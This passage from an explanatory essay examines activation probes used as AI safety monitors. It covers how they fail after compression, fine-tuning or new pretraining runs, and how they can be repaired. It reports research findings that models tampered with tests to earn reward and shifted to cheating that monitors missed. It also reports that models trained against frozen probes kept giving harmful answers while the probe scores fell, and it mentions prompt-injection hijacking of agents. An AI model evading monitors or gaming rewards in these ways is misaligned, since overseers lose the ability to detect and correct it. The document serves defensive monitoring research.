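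If copies did learn after release, it would matter whether they shared what they learned. Under Hinton's scheme, copies average their weight changes and all end up with the same new weights. If this turns the concept direction by an angle θ, the frozen readout gets worse, but the designer can refit it once and use the new readout on every copy.

Now suppose the copies learn separately and never average. If v is the original concept direction, the direction in copy i becomes

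vᵢ = cos θ · v + sin θ · uᵢ,

where uᵢ has length 1, is at right angles to v and varies at random from copy to copy. When there are many copies, the random parts cancel, and the best single readout for all of them is still v. For a 60-degree turn its AUROC stays at 0.92, however much labelled data the designer has, and only a separate fit for each copy would do better. The designer would then have the neuroscientist's problem, though with far better recording equipment.

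### A blind spot in every copy

When a shared readout misses something, every copy misses it. Suppose ten systems each fail to detect 10% of attacks. If they are copies with the same readout, one attack in ten gets past all of them and the other nine get past none. If their errors were independent, one attack in ten billion would get past all ten, but 65% would get past at least one. In both cases, an attack gets past one system on average.

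Which arrangement is safer depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs just one system to help write malicious software would prefer ten different ones, since one of them will probably comply. Identical copies are better for someone who hides instructions in a web page to hijack every AI agent that reads it, because a page that works on one copy works on all. The attacker can also test attempts on one copy and reuse whatever succeeds. Developers often train their monitors on similar examples, so errors in real systems are seldom independent and variety helps less than these figures suggest.

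The Gemini probes missed many disguised attacks. To test them, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as parts of stories, then checked that the responses were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts. Another probe, found by an automated search over designs, missed 27.61%, but it missed 11.28% of a set of publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 2.41% for the selected probe. Since the two probes have different weaknesses, using both might catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

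A designer can therefore give identical copies more than one kind of monitor without changing their weights. The Gemini researchers also let a probe decide the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide. Determined attackers still had a good chance of success, and the researchers doubt that anyone can prevent this entirely. Because the copies are identical, a developer who learns of a blind spot can fix the readout once and send the new version to every copy.

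A designer's readout has to work on far fewer networks than one specified by the genome, because copies of a model share the same weights, while even identical twins have different brains. Small differences between machines do little to weaken this advantage. A readout that fails in a new context usually needs better training examples or a new threshold rather than a separate fit for each copy. The advantage lasts only until the developer changes the weights, and the designer would lose it sooner if copies began to learn separately.

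## Keeping a readout working after fine-tuning and in new versions

A readout that works on identical copies of a model can fail on all of them when the developer changes the weights. How badly it fails depends on whether the developer compresses the model, fine-tunes it or replaces it with one from a new pretraining run. Fine-tuned and compressed models from one pretraining run form a lineage, and a readout is much more likely to keep working after a change within a lineage than after a move to a new one.

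### Frozen probes after compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that are unsafe rather than merely unsafe-sounding. Duan then changed the models with five compression methods and seven kinds of fine-tuning while keeping the probes fixed, which gave 2,520 test results across models, targets, layers and probe seeds. Duan counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large.

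| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Probes with a large drop | Probes ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit compression | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other compression of the weights alone | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Compression of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a separate adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
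| Fine-tuning on top of 4-bit compression | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage was almost the same whether the adapter was merged into the weights or run alongside them, so it came from the change in what the network computes. Duan suggests that compression does less damage because its methods, unlike fine-tuning, are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which tends to keep the activations the same too.

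The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of results, compared with 8% for the probes that detected truly unsafe requests. Two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning had directly retrained how the model handles personal information, which may explain part of the gap. The 2,520 results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, because they come from only two models, and five probes fitted to overlapping samples of the same activations will tend to succeed or fail together.

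Bakker and Louizos ran a similar test on two Qwen2.5 models and confirmed the main contrast, but compression hurt probes more on the smaller model. Ordinary probes lost less than 0.005 AUROC when the model with 7 billion weights was compressed. On the model with 3 billion weights, the probes lost 0.023 after 8-bit compression and 0.036 after 4-bit compression.

The two studies got different results for probes built from XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. These were Duan's sturdiest probes, with a median loss of half a point over all changes. But when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned the larger Qwen model on a few hundred examples of refusals, their ordinary probes lost between 4.8 and 8.1 points on average. The studies used different fine-tuning data and probe recipes, and it is unclear which difference matters. A designer should therefore test their own monitor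 after each update rather than rely on an average from someone else's benchmark.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

A model update can also make a monitor's threshold unreliable even when harmful inputs still score above harmless ones almost as reliably as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to the next version of each model.

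The false-positive rate rose most for Mistral-7B, from 1.01% on the base version, which comes straight from pretraining, to 15.12% on the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

A shift in the scores is enough to produce such a result. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update raises every harmless score by 1.3, the threshold is now only 2.33 − 1.3 = 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and the share above it is

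1 − Φ(1.03) ≈ 15%.

If harmful scores rise by the same amount as harmless scores, the AUROC does not change, as in the example of agent work. A monitor that handles a million harmless messages a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000, and checking its AUROC would not reveal the increase.

The same update also raised the scores of harmful prompts, so the Mistral probe caught 79.1% of them, up from 39.6%. When harmful prompts are rare, the extra detections don't make up for the extra false alarms. If one message in a thousand is harmful, about one alarm in 26 is correct before the update and about one in 190 after it.

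Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to such shifts. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts is 1.64 standard deviations above their average score. If that average rose by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold would flag about 37% of them, a sevenfold increase compared with fifteenfold at the stricter threshold. In the Mistral case, the measured increase at the 5% threshold was about fivefold.

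A shift in the average score alone usually doesn't explain a change in the false-positive rate. Among 120 comparisons where the rate moved noticeably, Shire and Kim could account for it to within a factor of 1.5 in 103 cases by allowing both the average score and its spread to change, but in only 32 cases with the average alone. A rise of 0.8 standard deviations in the average, with a spread 1.5 times as wide, would also produce a rate of about 15%.

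An update can also make a monitor too lenient. When Mistral's instruction-tuned model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC fell by only 0.004. This failure is harder to notice, since a team that sees fewer alarms may conclude that fewer people are sending harmful requests.

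In 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. It at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons that started from base models, and in two of the other nine, which mostly involved models that already had some instruction training. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differed in how they formatted the prompts, but they describe a concurrent study that also found smaller threshold shifts in models with earlier instruction training.

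The fine-tuning data also matters. The same researchers fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions or on safety examples, for 25, 100 or 400 steps. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate typically missed its target by a factor of about 1.6 with general instructions and about 10 with one of the safety datasets. Longer training did not make this worse. Each combination had only one training run, so the difference between the two kinds of data is more convincing than the exact factors.

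### Repairs that need no new labels

If an update moves a concept without destroying it, the old readout still contains useful information about where to look. Take a set of ordinary prompts, with no labels, and run them through both the old model and the new one. For each prompt x this gives old activations h(x) and new activations h′(x). Then find the grid of numbers A that makes

Σₓ ‖A h′(x) − h(x)‖²

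as small as possible, so that A translates new activations into old ones. The frozen readout w can now score translated activations. Since w · (A h′) = (Aᵀw) · h′, this is the same as giving the new model a new readout, Aᵀw, whose direction comes from the old readout and the unlabelled prompts.

Duan tested this realignment on a separate grid of 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111 without new labels. Regaining half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a fairly low bar, but many probes did much better. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Deliberately mismatching the pairs of activations made the probes worse, as expected if the translation had captured a real correspondence between them.

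Realignment is less reliable for the threshold. When Shire and Kim fitted the translation as an unrestricted map like A, with a penalty on large entries, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. When the map could only rotate and flip the activations, the rate missed by that much in 13 of 27.

Resetting the threshold directly worked better and took less effort. The researchers ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. In all nine comparisons that started from base models, the average false-positive rate on new prompts returned to within about 4% of its target. The designer already knew the stored prompts were harmless when setting the first threshold, so the reset needs no new labels, but the prompts must resemble the traffic the monitor will see.

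A threshold set on 1,000 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so the true rate will typically be off by about a third by chance. With 10,000 prompts, the error is about a tenth. Resetting the threshold also can't restore sensitivity that the update removed. In the Mistral case, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% originally.

When realignment is not enough, the designer can refit the probe with labelled examples. Across 42 of Duan's cases, this recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on fine-tuned versions of the open OLMo-3 models than on the base models, however many labels were used to fit them. Fine-tuning made the information easier to find, at least for that concept.

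Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, may do more lasting damage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model during training with a reward for coding. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of this loss, with the score still falling to 0.792. The remaining loss suggests that the information had become harder for any probe of that type to extract, and that a better translation between old and new activations would not recover it.

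A designer can also choose a readout that tolerates fine-tuning better. Bakker and Louizos compared ordinary probes with their distance-based ones, which use only angles to a set of anchors. After fine-tuning on refusals, the distance-based probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points of AUROC on the larger Qwen model, while ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1. On the smaller model, the distance-based probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points, compared with 8.0 to 9.8 for ordinary probes. The advantage depended on combining several layers, and on the larger model, single-layer distance-based probes mostly did worse than ordinary ones.

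### What a shared starting point preserves

All these repairs rely on the old and new networks having much in common. One experiment shows how much. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, wanted to give language models false beliefs for safety research by fine-tuning them on invented documents. They trained on the base model, recorded the resulting change in every weight, Δ, and then added that change to the finished assistant:

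θ_new = θ_assistant + Δ,

where θ stands for a model's full list of weights. The assistant had been through long further training that Δ knew nothing about. The addition worked anyway. On Qwen3-14B, the modified assistant believed in the invented companies and people as firmly as one that the researchers had fine-tuned directly. The researchers found that one such change also worked at every later stage of OLMo-3's training.

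As with Hinton's averaging of weight changes, adding Δ makes sense only if each weight still does much the same job in both models.

How a developer updates a model also affects existing readouts. Nutter and colleagues fitted probes on the unmodified Qwen model to distinguish real entities from fictional ones, with an AUROC of 0.84. The probes' AUROC fell to 0.65 after direct fine-tuning, but only to 0.75 when the researchers added Δ instead. On Llama-3.3-70B the two methods gave almost the same result, so the benefit may be limited to some models.

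Another experiment shows that when two models share a starting point, fine-tuning one on the other's output can transfer traits nobody intended. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When teacher and student came from different base models, the preference generally did not transfer. An exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which an OpenAI developer said had begun from the same initial weights.

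The mathematics explains why the start matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, with Δ small. Let J be the grid of numbers that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes, starting from θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs at all, changes the student's weights by

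ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can never be negative. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore pulls the student's weights toward the teacher's, along with whatever else those weights do. If the student starts from different weights, its own sensitivities K take the place of Jᵀ's side of the product, and nothing guarantees the sign of the result.

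Cloud and colleagues also showed this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits and trained the student to copy only those, on images of pure noise. The student still classified more than half of real digits correctly if it had the same starting weights as the teacher, but it did not learn the digits if its starting weights were different.

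A student model trained to imitate a teacher that started from the same initial weights tends to develop similar internals, so the teacher's readouts may work on the student. But unwanted traits can also pass between models in the same lineage through data that look harmless, so a designer can't infer that a successor lacks a trait just because the trait never appears in its training data.

### Moving a readout to a new pretraining run

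A new version of a model doesn't always come from a new pretraining run. In Shire and Kim's experiments, a probe fitted to the instruction-tuned Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.979 on that model and 0.975 on Qwen2.5-7B, without adjustment. The two models would be unlikely to share coordinates this closely if they had started from unrelated random weights. Developers don't always say which model a new one was trained from, so running the old probe on it is a useful first test.

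If the weights really are new, an ordinary readout is no better than a random direction, but a distance-based probe can still transfer to the new model. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one list, then measure its angles to the anchors. This gives one entry per anchor, whatever the model's width or depth, so the designer doesn't have to find matching layers in the two models. Transferring the probe requires running the same anchors through the new model once, but no new labels.

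When several older models have labels, the researchers check which model's probe transfers best among those models, then move that probe to the new model. The table compares the moved probe with a distance-based probe that used labels from the new model.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, trained on the new model | AUROC, moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a school science question | 0.994 | 0.993 |
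| Correct answer to a general knowledge question | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer to a question that invites a common mistake | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response to a curated prompt | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response in a real conversation | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Moved probes kept at least 85% of above-chance AUROC on average, but some failed completely. Most of the loss on questions that invite common mistakes came from Llama-3.2-3B. Every probe moved to that model scored close to chance, although a probe trained on it worked well. The maths probe that failed on GPT-OSS-20B is a similar case.

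The safety monitors also performed worse on models from outside the original group. For unsafe responses to curated prompts, the moved probe scored 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B. These newer models gave so few unsafe responses that both estimates are very uncertain, which makes it hard to tell whether a monitor works.

Bakker and Louizos found that transfer tends to be worse when the new model performs poorly at the task. On general knowledge, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion scored 0.948, nearly as high as a probe trained on the large model (0.960). A probe moved in the other direction performed almost at chance. Developers' new models are usually better than their old ones, which should help transfer, but the maths probe failed on GPT-OSS even though GPT-OSS could solve the maths problems.

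AUROC also understates how much performance a monitor loses at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the maths probe recognised 49% of correct solutions when the researchers trained it on the new model and 39% when they moved it from another model. A monitor that may flag only 1% of harmless inputs would probably lose more. The designer can set the threshold with harmless prompts from the new model, as after fine-tuning, but needs labelled harmful examples to measure what share of harmful cases the probe catches. A moved probe is therefore best used as a temporary monitor while the designer collects labels, or on a model whose outputs the designer has no permission to label.

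### Drift within one lifetime

Brains change too, and an animal can't freeze its neural connections the way developers can freeze a model's weights. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues recorded from the same neurons in the smell-processing cortex of mice for weeks. On any one day, each odour produced a consistent pattern of activity. But the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the first day's patterns was almost at chance 32 days later. Training the mice to fear an odour did not stabilise its pattern. Smelling the same odour every day slowed the drift, which sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

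This gradual change in how neurons respond to the same thing is called representational drift. Like a model update, it can make a frozen readout stale, though the brain is never replaced. Some areas drift less, or in a way that is easy to correct. Juan Gallego, Lee Miller and colleagues (2020) recorded from the movement areas of monkeys for up to two years. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so a fixed decoder gradually failed. After they aligned the overall patterns of activity from different days, a decoder could predict the monkeys' movements throughout. The method resembles the label-free realignment of language models.

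An animal that depends on a drifting representation has to keep adjusting the readout. Small, frequent corrections work well. If the concept direction in the 4,096-dimension example turned steadily by 90 degrees over 32 days, a frozen readout would end at chance. A readout realigned each night would have to correct for less than 3 degrees at a time, and would keep an AUROC of 0.998 throughout. Byrnes's thought assessors would adjust in this way, because innate signals keep correcting them.

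A readout can sometimes correct itself without any outside signal. Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary (2022) showed in simulations that downstream neurons can track a slowly drifting code by using their own responses as a guide. In the worked example, suppose the concept is present in half of all cases and its direction has turned by 60 degrees. With its threshold midway between the two groups, the old readout still sorts 84% of cases correctly. Its answers can then serve as labels for a new readout, built by subtracting the average activity in the cases labeled absent from the average in those labeled present. With plenty of examples, the new readout is about 15 degrees from the concept's current direction, and a second round reduces the angle to about 1 degree. After a turn of 90 degrees, the procedure fails because the old readout's answers carry no information about the concept.

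Monitors for rare events can't easily use this method. If one message in a thousand is an attack, most flagged messages are false alarms, and a readout that learned from them would reinforce its own mistakes. The method also depends on the concept being the clearest division in the data. If emails differ from chats more sharply than fraud differs from honest business, the readout may gradually start detecting emails instead of fraud.

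Unlike an animal's readouts, a frozen monitor gets no corrections unless its developer makes them. But the developer updates the model in separate, scheduled steps and can test the monitor between training and release, a pause that an animal never gets.

### What passes to the next generation

An animal's corrected readouts disappear when it dies. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) makes this loss central to his explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly, as part of an argument against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead in the same way. Each generation of animals performs billions of steps of learning, then dies, passing on only small changes in its genes. Humans partly avoid this loss by passing on knowledge through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives, culture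 accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does.

Pope concedes that developers train each new AI from scratch, but he expects most alignment techniques to carry over anyway. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a trained model's internal details, as readouts do. His argument about inheritance therefore supports a narrower conclusion about monitors than about AI development in general.

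Even so, developers keep far more from an old model than an animal passes on to its offspring. They still have the old weights, so they can run the old and new models side by side, which realignment requires. They also have the labelled examples, harmless prompts and anchors, along with a record of the earlier probe's failures, such as honest emails it mistook for fraud or attacks it missed, which they can add to the examples for the next probe. They can run all these examples through the new model in an afternoon, whereas parents can describe a danger to a child but can't pass on the experiences that taught them to recognise it.

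A developer can pass on a fitted readout to other models descended from the same pretraining run, whereas genes pass on only the means of training one. After a new pretraining run, only the examples and anchors carry over, and readouts that monitor the model's own conduct need new labels.

### A verdict for each kind of change

The designer can usually keep the readout after compressing the model. A few probes do get much worse, though, and small models may be more sensitive, so it makes sense to run stored harmless and harmful prompts through the compressed model and compare the scores. More drastic methods need more care. Shire and Kim describe a study in which pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, lowered the share of prompts that a fixed threshold flagged. The designer's situation is still very different from the genome's, because the concept has hardly moved and the designer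 knows where it was.

After fine-tuning a model, the designer should treat every readout as out of date until it passes a test that measures the false-positive rate at the actual threshold as well as the AUROC. The first fix to try is resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, which takes little effort and is often enough. If the probe still misses too many labelled harmful prompts, the designer can try realignment and reset the threshold again, then refit the probe with labels if that fails. Long reinforcement learning calls for the most caution because it may make a concept harder to detect with any of these methods. Fine-tuning is more like representational drift within one animal than the genome's problem across individuals. The designer has better records than the animal does but has to arrange the corrections deliberately.

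A new pretraining run puts the designer back in the genome's position, unable to fit the readout until training has finished. Distance-based probes can shorten the time without a working readout, and they do this well on average. But a safety monitor that may score 0.58 on the next model needs fresh labels before anyone relies on it. A developer who plans to replace models every few months should therefore put more effort into the labelled examples than into any one probe, because the examples can be reused on the next model.

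## Rewarding a concept while the model is still learning it

In a new pretraining run, the developer has no working readout of a concept until the model learns it. This matters little for a monitor, because nobody uses the model before training ends. But a reward is supposed to influence training, so waiting for the model to learn the concept defeats part of its purpose. To discourage deception from the first step, the reward has to respond to something before the model has any representation of deception.

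A reward also changes the network it reads. Suppose the designer adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

L = L_task + λ · (average of w · h(x)),

where L_task is the ordinary loss, w is the readout, h(x) are the activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training favours any change to the weights that lowers the total. It might remove the deception, or it might alter the activations so that the readout gives the same deception a lower score. The score can therefore fall while the behaviour persists. A monitor that plays no part in training does not create this pressure.

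Developers mostly avoid the first difficulty by applying rewards after pretraining, when many concepts already have a place in the model. But a model can also pick up new habits during reinforcement learning, such as cheating on tests, and these may have no settled place when the reward starts. A designer facing this problem has five main options.

### Rewarding only what the model writes

Developers fix a language model's vocabulary before training, so the output for the word "yes" has the same position whatever the seed. They can therefore write a rule for scoring outputs without knowing anything about the model's internals, use it from the first training step, and reuse it on the next model.

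Such a rule is the counterpart of an innate detector. Output checks can be far more discerning than the cue a gosling relies on, since a designer can run the model's code or have another model read its answers. But an output check rewards any answer that passes it, right or wrong. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where it could earn full marks either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test. When they penalised every answer that their monitor flagged, the model switched to kinds of tampering that the monitor missed. The size of the penalty made little difference.

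*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives another example. The researchers started with a Mistral-7B model that readily complied with harmful requests and trained it on 750 pairs of answers to prefer the harmless one in each pair. The average harm score of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.15. But when the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, the score fell only from 0.77 to 0.66. The model had learned not to begin a harmful answer, which is much less than the researchers wanted. With 5,000 pairs, the two scores fell to 0.11 and 0.27.

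If fairly simple innate rewards lead most people to care about their families, as Turner concludes, rewards on outputs might also lead a model to learn the intended concept. But evolution had many generations to adjust those rewards, while a developer can afford only a few large pretraining runs.

### Pausing the run to look for the concept

The designer could instead train without the reward for a while, save a checkpoint, fit a readout to it and then resume training with the reward. This works only if the concept has formed by the checkpoint and stays in roughly the same place afterwards.

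Researchers have much more evidence on when simple skills form than on when abstract concepts such as deception do. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form within a short window early in training. Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several such mechanisms through the training of Pythia models. The mechanisms appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes and kept working in the same way, but the attention heads that carried them out sometimes changed. A readout attached to one head could therefore stop working even though the ability had stabilized.

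Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested whether a probe fitted early in pretraining still works later. Their probes use a model's activations on a question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. One type is a small separate network that takes activations from every layer as input, and another adds an adapter to the model's own weights. The table gives the AUROC over six benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

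| Model and probe | Fitted early, tested on the same checkpoint | Fitted early, tested on the last checkpoint | Fitted late, tested on the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, separate network | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| OLMo-3 7B, adapter | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| Apertus-8B, separate network | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |

"Early" means step 200,000 of more than 1.4 million for OLMo-3, and step 400,000 of about 2.6 million for Apertus. The separate network lost little over the rest of training, and refitting it late gained only 0.03 to 0.04. The adapter lost most of its value. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on particular weights, which kept changing.

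They conclude that the relation between activations and success is a property of the architecture, independent of the specific weights. The results don't support a claim that broad, because they tested each probe only on later checkpoints of the run it came from, which all descend from the same early weights. The results also don't cover the first seventh of training, and the probes predict benchmark success, which is not a concept that a designer would reward. A plain linear probe, the kind most often used to find a concept, reached only 0.58 on the one checkpoint where they report it.

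Nobody trained OLMo-3 or Apertus to lower these probes' scores, either. A designer who resumes training with a reward based on a frozen readout has to deal with both the readout's ordinary decay and the pressure from the reward.

The designer also has to decide when to pause training. Early in the run the concept may not have formed yet, and late in the run little training is left for the reward to influence. A probe produces an output whether or not the concept has formed, so the designer needs held-out tests to tell. Pausing several times would help, and pausing very often amounts to refitting the readout throughout training.

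### Refitting the readout as training goes on

The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group tested how much refitting matters in the compliant Mistral model and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed. They fitted a probe to the activations in layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. They then fine-tuned the model for up to 50 steps, without showing it any examples of refusals. In each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, the probe scored every token, and the update lowered any score that was not clearly on the harmless side. A second loss term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

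The researchers compared freezing the probe, updating it from its current weights after every step, and retraining it from scratch after every step. Updating and retraining both reused the original 1,500 labelled answers, run through the changed model, so neither needed new labels. The researchers also repeated the comparison with a set of 16 non-linear probes that flagged a token if any one of them did.

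| Model and readout | Harm score before training | Frozen | Updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models went on giving harmful answers. Refitting the probes during training reduced the harmful answers, and neither refitting method was consistently better. The scores come from 40 requests, so a difference such as 0.06 versus 0.09 means little. The refitted linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so a probe's final direction could have almost nothing in common with its original one.

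The concept remained readable after training. New linear probes fitted to the models trained against updated probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. The method also worked for honesty in Qwen3-14B. On a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe and to 75% with a set of them.

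This result bears on a dispute about whether developers should train on a model's internals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, because a model might learn to evade the tools that auditors rely on. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researching it is reasonable. The frozen probes failed much as Mowshowitz feared, but the refitted ones did not, at least over 50 steps.

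The models almost never refused harmful requests outright, and much of what they wrote in response was garbled, especially Mistral's output. One model answered a request for dangerous instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe penalised harmfulness without specifying what a good answer would be, so nothing in the training encouraged a polite refusal. On Llama, training on pairs of answers also gave better protection against one type of attack.

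Refitting the probe from the start of pretraining would be a harder test. Early on, it could probably separate harmful from harmless answers only by crude differences, such as which words occur, and a reward based on it would teach the model to avoid those words. The teaching signal would also have to stay accurate over hundreds of thousands of steps. Byrnes's thought assessors have a similar task, but their corrections come from innate circuits that learning can't alter. Learning can't alter the designer's labelled answers either, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and a model could change its behaviour in those situations alone.

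### Choosing the place in advance

A designer can also decide beforehand where the concept will go and restrict learning so that it ends up there. For each example, training calculates how a small change in every weight would affect the loss. This list of numbers is the gradient, and training moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask m that depends on the example x:

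Δθ = −η · m(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θ,

where θ stands for the weights, η sets the size of the step and the multiplication works entry by entry. If m(x) is 1 for a small reserved group of weights and 0 for all others, whatever the model learns from x goes into the reserved group. The whole network still processes every example.

Turner helped introduce the method, a way around the limit he had described two years earlier. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 303 million weights and reserved a single entry of its residual stream for one word. Whenever the next word in the text was "California", the gradient could flow back only through that entry in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with the entry were forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which the researchers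 had routed. Adding a number to this entry steered the model toward writing about California.

If the seed determines the concept's direction v, as in the calculation of the loss from choosing early, a readout w chosen beforehand can match v only by luck. With gradient routing, the designer chooses w first, and training then aligns v with w.

Cloud and colleagues call the spread to related words absorption. It happens partly because training changes a model less when the model already predicts well. When a model gives the correct next word a probability p, training pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If the reserved weights raise p from 0.1 to 0.9 on a passage that nobody routed, 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so all the other weights learn much less about the topic. This works only if the reserved weights help process the passage. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in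 a comparison design that kept separate modules for labelled and unlabelled text.

Absorption makes incomplete labels tolerable, and nobody can label all the relevant text in a pretraining collection. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units in each block of layers for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish stories still mostly changed the reserved weights, so deleting those weights removed more of the model's Spanish than leaving the labelled stories out of training would have, though the model's English was somewhat worse. As models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network.

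They also reserved weights for biology in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, which took about 6% more computation. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover its former performance. A model whose biology knowledge another method had suppressed after training needed only 13 million, so the first model evidently had not just stored its biology knowledge in other weights.

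Units reserved for one concept may also hold others. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model relied on them at least as much for ordinary text. The damage became specific to biology only after 32 steps of repair training on ordinary text. A monitor that treated activity in those units as a sign of virology would probably have raised many false alarms.

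The method can also move knowledge that a model already has. In some models, called mixtures of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel modules, the experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a procedure in which hazardous text updates only a few chosen experts, while general text updates only the others and cannot use the chosen ones. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts then decays because hazardous text no longer updates them.

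Ward and colleagues brought routing to reinforcement learning. They added two sets of new units to Qwen3-8B, one of them disposable. Answers that the monitor flagged as cheating updated only the disposable set, and all other answers updated both. The monitor never changed the reward, so the model got no extra reward for evading it. The researchers then deleted the disposable set.

Cheating fell almost to zero, including the kinds that the monitor could not recognise. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the researchers deleted the disposable set without having routed anything, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles. The method needed a second, similar task without opportunities to cheat, to teach the model to work without the disposable units, and a designer may not always have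 one. The method gave similar results in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, and when the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models' coding work.

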